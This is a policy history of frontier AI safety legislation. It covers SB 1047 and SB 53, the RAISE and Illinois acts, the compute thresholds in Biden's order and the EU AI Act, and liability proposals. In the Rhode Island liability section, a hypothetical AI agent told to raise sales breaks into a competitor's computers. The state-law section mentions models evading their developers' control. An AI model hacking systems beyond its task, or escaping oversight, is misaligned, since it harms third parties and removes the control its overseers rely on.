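The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly approved the amended version 49–15 in August, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–9, according to Astral Codex Ten. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security", while smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten argued that this was a pretext, because opponents had demanded that the bill leave small developers alone and nobody wanted it to cover them. It suggested that Newsom was repaying wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway. The blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill and said that some of the motives it described were guesses. But there is some reason to doubt Newsom's explanation, because a year after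 the veto he signed a law that also selected models by the computation used to train them.

### The road to SB 53

Although Wiener now had a complete bill that both chambers had passed, he started with another statement of intent when he tried again on January 7, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) initially consisted of one sentence stating lawmakers' intent to establish safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI. It mentioned possibly using findings from a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

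The group's first recommendations were not expected until the summer. Wiener told KQED that he couldn't wait that long to introduce a bill but might include some or all of the recommendations later. He could reuse clauses from SB 1047, but he spent much of 2025 finding out which ones the governor would now accept.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), developers must publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents, and respect whistleblower protections. Wiener's office said in a release that SB 53 put into law safety practices that several companies had already adopted voluntarily. Calvin had described SB 1047 similarly, but SB 1047 also gave the state grounds to stop a dangerous release.

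SB 53 kept SB 1047's 10²⁶ threshold, published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections, and plan for CalCompute. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, customer checks by cloud companies, and outside audits. It also dropped the special liability provisions, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Carnegie found the same shift from liability to transparency in bills in New York and Michigan.

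### How clauses traveled to other states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed late in 2025. The version the legislature passed that June was closer to SB 1047 than the final law was, because it would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought most of the wording into line with California's new law.

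Drafters refined the text as they went, as one clause shows. In March 2024, SB 1047's list of hazardous capabilities included acting autonomously in a way "that would be criminal if done by a human" and causing $500 million in damage. Read literally, that covered any crime, however minor in itself. By June the clause required a serious or violent felony under California's penal code. New York's law covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, carried out without meaningful human oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That list is specific and works in a state with a different penal code.

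The definition of a disaster also became more exact. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The California and New York laws both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. *Risk Assessment*, in The New Republic, describes the New York law as a replica of California's and notes that both also include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

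New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, while California's SB 53 generally gives them 15 days. New York's fines are lower than SB 1047's, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on a model, excluding labor, could have faced penalties of $10 million and $30 million.

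Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Dougherty (2026), in an article of the same title, described the act as modeled on the California and New York measures. It requires large developers to hire independent auditors, which advocates had sought unsuccessfully in both earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers must run an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns and send monthly updates to those who use it.

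| | SB 1047, August 2024 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Status in late 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect in 2027 |

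Existing text helped the later states. MultiState found that the three laws had nearly identical definitions, requirements, and enforcement mechanisms, and legislators in New York and Illinois did not have to write their own definition of a frontier developer. But they were mostly copying a law that had already passed a governor's review and that large companies could accept. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the common approach as the basis for a national standard. Illinois's audit requirement is the best sign that an idea from a rejected bill can also be useful later, although the state's drafters could have taken it from many sources besides SB 1047.

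New York may revive another rejected idea, a "kill switch" for AI. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could require one. The office that will administer the RAISE Act opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

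Michigan's HB 4668 and a Massachusetts Senate bill would also require companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Neither appears to have passed by late October 2026, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier AI laws.

Congress could still stop more states from adopting such laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, much as the state laws do. It would also prohibit states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

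## Compute thresholds that became official rules in 2023

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 1047 came from an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Less than six weeks later, European negotiators agreed on an AI Act with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither threshold required a model bill from a safety group. Officials in Washington and Brussels were already working on their own documents, and outsiders could influence them by suggesting a few paragraphs or even a single figure.

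### What Biden's order required

The part of Executive Order 14110 that dealt most directly with frontier models was section 4.2, which takes up about two pages of the Federal Register (2023). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring three kinds of information from companies that were developing powerful models or intended to:

1. What they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the training process from attackers.
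2. Who held the model's weights, and how the company protected them.
3. How the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of it, and what the company had done in response. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to include any tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

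Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order set a separate threshold for each case.

| What the rule covered | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

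The drafters counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by doing its arithmetic in whole numbers. They also treated the figures as provisional, to be replaced by the Secretary of Commerce with more carefully considered technical conditions that would be updated regularly.

Biden could impose these duties without a vote in Congress because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defense. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government but didn't require them to get its permission, so a company could report that its model had done badly in a safety test and then release it.

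The reporting rules also had a fragile legal basis. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that the next administration might overturn them or that a court might reject this use of the Defense Production Act. It added that the Commerce bureau receiving the reports lacked the resources to coordinate a response to them.

### Where 10²⁶ came from

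The 10²⁶ figure had been in print since July, when Anderljung and colleagues published "Frontier AI Regulation". In an appendix, they suggested a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", to reassure small and academic developers that the law would not apply to them. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. The paper also gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a simple test for potentially dangerous models, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes that passage.

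On September 19, Jeff Alstott, who had earlier worked on technology and national security at the White House, gave a Senate subcommittee the same number. He was then at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) made six recommendations. One was to require strict security from developers of frontier models, and Alstott suggested that the rule might start at 10²⁶ operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also recommended that owners report large clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips.

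The order appeared six weeks later, and RAND had helped with it. The main public account of that help is a hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, from Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. Politico later reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

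Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, which is an overstatement. Alstott wanted independent assessments before training and before release, so that an unsafe model could be held back, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The order only made companies share test results. Alstott would have required developers to keep their models secure, but the order required them to describe their security. The order's cluster threshold was also far higher than his example. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chips of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second, a tenth of the order's threshold.

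Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell whether RAND put 10²⁶ into the order or White House staff took it from the July paper. The origin of the biological threshold is even less clear. Alstott's biological proposals concerned companies that make synthetic DNA, not the training of models. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialized biological tools, because data quality matters more for these tools and they take roughly a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models.

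RAND had ties to the AI safety field, though it isn't a safety organization in the same sense as the Center for AI Safety. Cruz noted in his letter that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, and that Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. If Politico was right, people with safety funding were writing official text in Washington that autumn, while the Center for AI Policy was still drafting its bill. But they wrote it for an executive order, so congressional staff like those who had asked Wasil for a draft could not have introduced it as a bill.

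Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, heard Alstott's testimony and eventually used the numbers. His bill of December 2024, fifteen months after the hearing, included the order's general thresholds for models and data centers. The White House had put them into the order six weeks after the hearing.

### The argument over going to the president

President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, within hours of returning to office, as Fortune (2025) reported. It had lasted less than fifteen months, and safety advocates have since disagreed about whether it was worth pursuing.

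In an online exchange that year, a defender of the order told Jason Green-Lowe that many people had not expected Congress to do anything significant soon, which made executive action the obvious alternative if time was short. The defender thought the order had drawn attention to safety testing inside the labs and made it more acceptable to talk about regulating training as well as deployment. Even a requirement only to report results might help, because a company that must disclose a bad result has a reason to avoid getting one.

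Green-Lowe replied that an executive order is by definition the work of one party, and that advocates should have found Republicans willing to endorse the policy publicly before anyone enacted it. He thought going around Congress was especially unwise for such a weak measure. The order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, so advocates would have needed Congress to pass stronger rules afterward, but they had annoyed many of the people whose votes they would need. Leicht likewise faulted safety advocates for failing to protect the order from partisan attack.

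Cruz's letter is good evidence that the order provoked Republicans. In it, Cruz calls the testing standards "woke" and treats section 4 as a plan to control speech, though the section is mostly about weapons, security and reporting. The letter is weaker evidence that a different approach would have avoided the conflict, because much of it concerns social media and misinformation, a dispute that began before the order. Trump was also likely to cancel a prominent Biden policy on AI whoever had proposed it.

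The order also did not put off every Republican. Romney and fellow Republican Jerry Moran backed the bill with the same thresholds a month before the repeal. In 2025, Green-Lowe himself found Republican staff who were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting for the new administration's position. His preferred method has also worked poorly so far. The Center for AI Policy sought support from both parties but never found a member to introduce its bill, and the defender's low expectations of Congress have proved correct.

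### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. A system for hiring workers, for example, could count as high-risk, and its supplier would then have to meet safety requirements. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, suppliers of pre-trained models were expected only to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that built systems from them.

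The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position over the next year and a half. Under Slovenia's presidency in 2021, its draft explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, added a new title that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems if customers might use them in high-risk ways. The Council adopted its final position on December 6, 2022, under the Czech presidency. It kept the French approach but left the Commission to settle the details later, and a supplier could avoid the requirements by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms.

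That vote came six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators. But the Council had already been writing rules for general-purpose AI for months.

Parliament was slower, so it had time to react. The text it adopted on June 14, 2023 put duties directly on developers of foundation models, regardless of how their customers used the models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and document any risks they couldn't remove. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties applied to models of any size, but Parliament also asked developers to record how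 much computing power they had used, which gave supporters of a compute threshold a clause to build on.

### What safety groups sent to Brussels

The two chambers and the Commission then had to agree on one text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. Several safety groups published proposals in time for these talks.

- **July 2023.** The Future of Life Institute (2023) issued recommendations on how to define general-purpose AI, how to divide duties between developers and their customers, when to require outside assessment, which loopholes to close, and what a European AI Office should do.
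- **September 27, 2023.** The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) set out a system of tiers for general-purpose AI, with requirements for each tier and a plan for enforcing them. The group, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, had been researching the subject for two years, which means it started more than a year before ChatGPT.
- **During the trilogues.** RCG, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, proposed an initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which only seven models then exceeded. It quoted Parliament's clause on computing power as a basis for the rule.

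Negotiators who wanted to use a definition or tier from these proposals knew where in the Act it would go. It is less certain how much exact wording the groups supplied, and nobody appears to have traced any sentence of the final Act to them.

Google (2023) used the same opportunity in an October paper to argue that any extra tier should depend on what a model could do in tests, "not compute, user number or training data". It wanted the Act to state general objectives and leave the details to voluntary codes or similar arrangements. Google lost the argument over compute, but the final Act relies heavily on a code of practice to explain what developers must do.

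### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in ten days

A compute threshold entered the negotiations late. On November 28, Spain, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, circulated a compromise, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It created a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and presumed that a model had the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Biden had signed his order four weeks earlier, so the Spanish drafters may have taken the number from it, or from Anderljung and colleagues.

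On December 8, the negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ after a final session that lasted 37 hours by Breton's count (*Statement by Commissioner Breton*, 2023). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that they had considered figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. It says the deal drew on non-public Commission work, and there is no clear record of who proposed the lower number.

The reason for the change may lie in the compromise text's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The most advanced model in late 2023 was probably GPT-4, which at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was above a threshold of 10²⁵ but below one of 10²⁶. Philipp Hacker (2023), a law professor, complained the next day that 10²⁵ was still too high, because only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others exceeded it. He relied on a study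 by The Future Society to identify these models.

The December deal's lower threshold put more models in the upper tier, but the deal also lightened the duties of providers below it. The Spanish draft had required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it by standard methods. The deal required this only of providers of models with systemic risk, who also had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Other providers mainly had to supply documentation and respect copyright.

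A threshold is also less decisive in the AI Act than it was in Biden's order. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the American threshold above the frontier, where it probably covered no existing model, and the European threshold at the frontier. By their scale, the 10²⁴ threshold in the Center for AI Policy's bill was below the frontier, a very cautious choice that risks burdening developers of harmless models.

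### Fine-tuning and other gaps

Developers keep training a model after its main training run, which is called fine-tuning, and a threshold can miss this additional computation. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the main run and 3 × 10²⁴ afterward. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the company exceeds the European threshold only if both stages count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that both do, because the Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training and an explanatory paragraph includes fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data. Biden's order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, so an American company that passed 10²⁶ only when fine-tuning was included could not have been sure whether it had to report.

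Anderljung and colleagues had noted in July 2023 that a developer could publish a model just below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until its total training compute exceeded the limit. They suggested minimal rules for openly releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. European officials later took a different approach, under which a company that modifies a model using more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP may have to take on the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The EU's AI Office assumed that no modification so far had been that large.

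Other critics objected to any threshold based on computation. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported that the investor Ben Horowitz asked on a 2024 podcast whether 10²⁶ might be the size of model needed to cure cancer. Biden's order would have let a company train that model and required it only to tell the government, so Horowitz's question applies better to a ban. The same article noted that people who had written such rules called them an imperfect starting point.

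### The thresholds since 2023

The European duties have applied since August 2025. The Act as adopted let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026 and gave providers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. In a comparison running to June 2026, CSIS found that EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. Leicht is more critical, arguing that safety advocates became associated with a large and unpopular law by trying to save the whole Act at the last minute, though they had mainly wanted its rules for general-purpose AI.

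The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may not last. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶. If the upper tier is supposed to contain only the most advanced models, the Commission will have to raise the threshold, which the Act lets it do without a new law. Industry groups have already asked for a higher threshold.

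In the United States, the federal reporting duties ended with Biden's order, but its 10²⁶ threshold survived in state law. California and New York both use it, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in state bills to that order. The federal government has now turned to testing. Trump's order of June 2026 calls for classified benchmarking of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and sets up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access before release. Secret tests measure danger more directly than computation does, but companies can't tell from their training plans whether a model will be covered, as they could under Biden's order.

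### A number, a paragraph or a bill

| Route | What outsiders needed to supply | What they could get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A number and some draft paragraphs | Duties that existing law already allowed, within weeks | The next president can cancel it |
| AI Act | A number, a definition or an amendment | Binding duties, with fines and an office to enforce them | The number may change in the last days of closed talks |
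| New act of Congress | A whole bill, or enough decisions for attorneys to write one | Potentially a license or a new agency | It needs a sponsor, a committee and a majority in both chambers |

For the first two routes, safety groups and the researchers close to them were reasonably well prepared in 2023. They had published a specific compute threshold by July. By the end of September, RAND had made concrete recommendations to the Senate, and two groups had made detailed recommendations to the EU. But the licensing system that the Center for AI Policy wanted still required a bill.

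Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, and members regularly attach provisions that have little to do with the armed forces. Advocates could have proposed adding a reporting duty like the one in section 4.2, which would have fit on a page or two and which a later president could not have revoked alone. They would still have needed a member to offer the amendment, but they would not have needed a complete statute on AI.

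## Liability rules: who had written them, and when

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a liability bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, on June 14, 2023, while Wasil was still visiting congressional offices. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 1993*, 2023) consists of one operative paragraph and one definition, so it was even shorter than an amendment on AI reporting would have been.

Section 230 of the Communications Act largely protects websites from lawsuits over what other people post on them. Under the bill, companies would lose most of that protection if the conduct behind a claim involved their "use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". They would keep section 230's protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

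The bill removed a defense but created no new right to sue. Someone harmed by an AI system would still have had to prove a claim under other law, usually negligence or product liability. The defense may have given AI companies little protection anyway, because experts and lawmakers already questioned whether section 230 covered material written by an AI system, according to Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* (2023).

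In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the request failed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined industry groups in a letter against the bill, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). In the letter, they warned of harm to free expression and content moderation. The word "involves" gave them some reason to worry, because a website that offered its users an AI writing tool might have lost its protection for any post written with that tool.

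The safety organizations wanted much more than this, but they hadn't drafted it as law. The Future of Life Institute had proposed strict liability in April 2023, and in August the Center for AI Policy said it had proposed the same for extreme harm. Neither appears to have published legislative text that year. California's SB 294 called for "strong liability", but Wiener's office described this as holding companies liable for foreseeable risks if they failed to take appropriate precautions. That is close to ordinary negligence, since a company that had taken those precautions would not have been liable.

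### Weil's case for strict liability

The most developed argument for going further came in January 2024 from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who also served on the Center for AI Policy's board. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposed changes to tort law, the law under which injured people sue those who harmed them. The article took about six months to research and write, so Weil was probably working on it during Schumer's forums.

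Weil starts from the economics of pollution. A company will take too much risk if it keeps the profits from a risky product while strangers bear part of the risk. Making the company pay for the harm should correct this. That should be easier for AI than for climate change, because a victim can often trace the harm to a particular system and its developer. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, gives two reasons why current American law would fall short.

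The first obstacle is that a victim must prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. If the model's behavior surprised everyone, nobody may know of such a precaution, and courts don't count not building the model at all as one. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, using the existing doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Judges could extend the doctrine to AI themselves, or a state legislature could instruct them to.

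Strict liability doesn't help with the second gap: most of the expected harm lies in disasters nobody could ever pay for. No court could award damages after human extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Weil proposes punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. If an AI system caused an accident that a court could deal with, the company would also pay for having risked a far worse one.

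Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose a company is about to release a model with these risks:

| Event | Chance | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident the company can pay for | 1 in 10 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Disaster for which nobody can collect | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

The release carries $1.01 billion in expected harm, but under strict liability alone the company expects to pay only $10 million. If the company could halve both risks for $100 million, it would spare the public $505 million in expected harm but save itself only $5 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't do it.

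To charge the company for the disaster as well, a court would divide the disaster's expected harm by the chance of the accident:

$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion in punitive damages.

The company would then face a one-in-ten chance of paying $10.1 billion, an expected cost of $1.01 billion. Halving the risks would save it an expected $505 million, so the $100 million safety measure would be well worth its cost.

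American law doesn't currently allow such an award. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil found no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. A court could change both rules, but Weil thought a legislature was more likely to. Such an award may also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation.

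Another advantage of legislation, if AI advances quickly, is that companies know in advance what they will owe, whereas judges can't announce a rule until a case reaches them. A statute could also require companies to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before training or releasing it, even if its executives thought the risk was negligible.

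### Objections and replies

One reader of Weil's summary worried that lawsuits would discourage only small incidents. The plan depends on small accidents happening first. If a dangerous model is likely to cause a disaster without warning, there will probably be no earlier lawsuit in which to charge for the risk. Weil agreed that the framework wouldn't work well in that case, or where executives mistakenly expected warnings to be rare. Compulsory insurance would help with the executives' mistake, but not much if insurers made it too.

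Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk alone. In the example, a filter that eliminated the $100 million accidents would reduce the company's expected liability from $1.01 billion to zero without changing the chance of the $10 trillion disaster. To address this, Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. If the accident came from a flaw unrelated to the disaster, the company would owe only compensation. This improves the incentive but would be very hard for courts to apply, because experts disagree about which failures of today's models are early signs of something worse.

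One commenter thought ordinary damages might be enough, because an incident on the scale of the September 11 attacks could bankrupt even Google or Meta. But once a company faces ruin, it has no further financial reason to avoid a disaster a thousand times larger. Another commenter suggested making the programmers, the operator and the company jointly responsible. Weil replied that this would increase the amount a victim could collect less than tenfold.

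Other governance specialists gave liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung (lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation") argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024) answered in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have the better case on disasters that come without warning, but Weil's is stronger where officials don't know which precautions to require, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to find out.

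The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, opposed private lawsuits over AI, arguing that lawyers who profit from enforcing rules don't necessarily act in the public interest. It mainly objected to lawsuits for statutory penalties in which nobody may have been harmed. Weil's rule would require an actual injury, although a possible $10 billion award would certainly attract lawyers.

### The wording that followed

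Four bills drafted in 2024 and 2025 contained quite different liability rules. The table lists SB 1047 twice because its August 2024 amendments changed what the state had to prove.

| Draft | Who may sue | What they must prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | Private parties and the government | Harm, without proof of carelessness, though some good-faith errors are excused | Never introduced |
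| SB 1047 before August 2024 | California's attorney general | A violation of the bill, whether or not harm followed | Amended |
| SB 1047 after August 2024 | California's attorney general | A violation and, for civil penalties, resulting harm or an imminent threat | Vetoed |
| Rhode Island bill, 2025 | People injured by a model they were not using | Conduct by the model that would be wrongful in a human | Senate version died in committee |
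| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a defective product | In committee |

The Center for AI Policy's clause came closest to Weil's full proposal. By Mowshowitz's account, section 14 combined strict liability with possible punitive damages and made each party responsible for a harm liable for all of it. A developer could not argue in its defense that its model was open source or that the model's misalignment was unforeseeable. Another section let the new agency require insurance. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far, and thought the center should compromise.

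SB 1047 gave injured people no claim of their own. The bill originally required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The August amendments changed this to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, and a court would consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how well it had investigated the risks. Calvin explained the change by noting that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Weil gives the same reason for abandoning the negligence standard. Still, the bill would have made negligence easier to show, because the attorney general could have compared companies' conduct with the protocols they had to publish.

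The amendments also clarified causation. A developer would not be responsible for a modified model if the criminal who modified it could have built an equally dangerous one from scratch.

In January 2025, Representative Lauren Carson introduced *H 5224* (2025), a strict liability bill for frontier developers, in the Rhode Island General Assembly. It is less than three pages long and takes its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million from SB 1047. A developer would have to pay damages, however careful it had been, if its model did something that would be negligent, criminal or otherwise wrongful in "an adult human of sound mind". Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to increase sales and it breaks into a competitor's computers. The competitor could recover damages from the developer if the shopkeeper neither intended the break-in nor could have anticipated it. The court would presume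 the agent had whatever intention a person acting that way would have had, so the developer could not object that software has no intentions.

The bill therefore makes a developer liable without proof of its own negligence, but still tests whether the AI system's conduct was at fault. If an AI system misses a tumor that a competent doctor would also have missed, the developer has a defense. The bill contains no punitive damages or insurance requirement, so it addresses only Weil's first gap. A developer is liable for copies of its model that someone else has spent up to $1 million fine-tuning, and anyone who spends more than $10 million fine-tuning a model becomes its developer. Between those amounts, it is unclear whether anyone is liable, probably because the first figure is missing a zero.

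Weil praised the bill as balanced in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Harvard College (2026) wrote in an event notice that he regularly consults with legislators, but neither document establishes that he drafted the bill. The Senate committee held the Senate version for further study in March 2025, and the bill died on June 20, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358*.

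Carson tried again in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which covers AI developers of any size and lets users sue too. But it makes the two defenses absolute and extends them to claims under existing law. A company that had trained its model carelessly could escape an ordinary negligence suit by showing that the model did as well as a human would have. Some victims would therefore be worse off than with no bill. The defenses still refer to a "covered model", a term the new version no longer defines. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* recorded no action after the bill's introduction as of June 2026.

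Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. Its findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them, and its product liability rules suit that kind of case better than a catastrophe. Someone who sues over a careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, and Weil expected victims to lack that proof. The act imposes strict liability for defective products, but the victim must first prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A court may infer a defect from the circumstances, which would help the victim. Two more senators joined them in March 2026, according to PRIA, a bill-tracking site, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* still showed the bill in the Judiciary Committee that June.

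### Wording for fifty states

In 2025 Green-Lowe listed strict liability among good policies that nobody had properly fleshed out. He wanted specific wording available in every state and lawsuits that would give judges a chance to adopt the rule themselves, and he urged readers to write a bill for their own state. Rhode Island already had a bill, but there was no general text for other states to use.

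The Future of Life Institute published a model liability bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, in July 2026, 39 months after it first recommended strict liability. The bill is seven pages long and leaves the state's name blank. It declares the development of frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP abnormally dangerous and makes their developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault. Such harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and the state's attorney general could also sue. A developer that published its model's weights would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that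 victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence.

The ARCH Act does not cover the accidents that Weil's plan depends on. The $100 million accident in the example falls below the bill's property threshold, so the developer would owe nothing extra for it. The bill has neither punitive damages nor compulsory insurance for disasters too large to pay for. The text also needs editing, because several clauses refer to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines, and the numbered definitions skip from three to five.

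Green-Lowe's complaint is thus mostly out of date, although nobody has adapted the wording to each state's existing tort law. The model bill appeared after most legislatures had finished for the year, so its first real test will come in 2027. Meanwhile, Vermont legislators have proposed their own liability standards (PRIA, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers*), and a New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable (EPIC, *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*).

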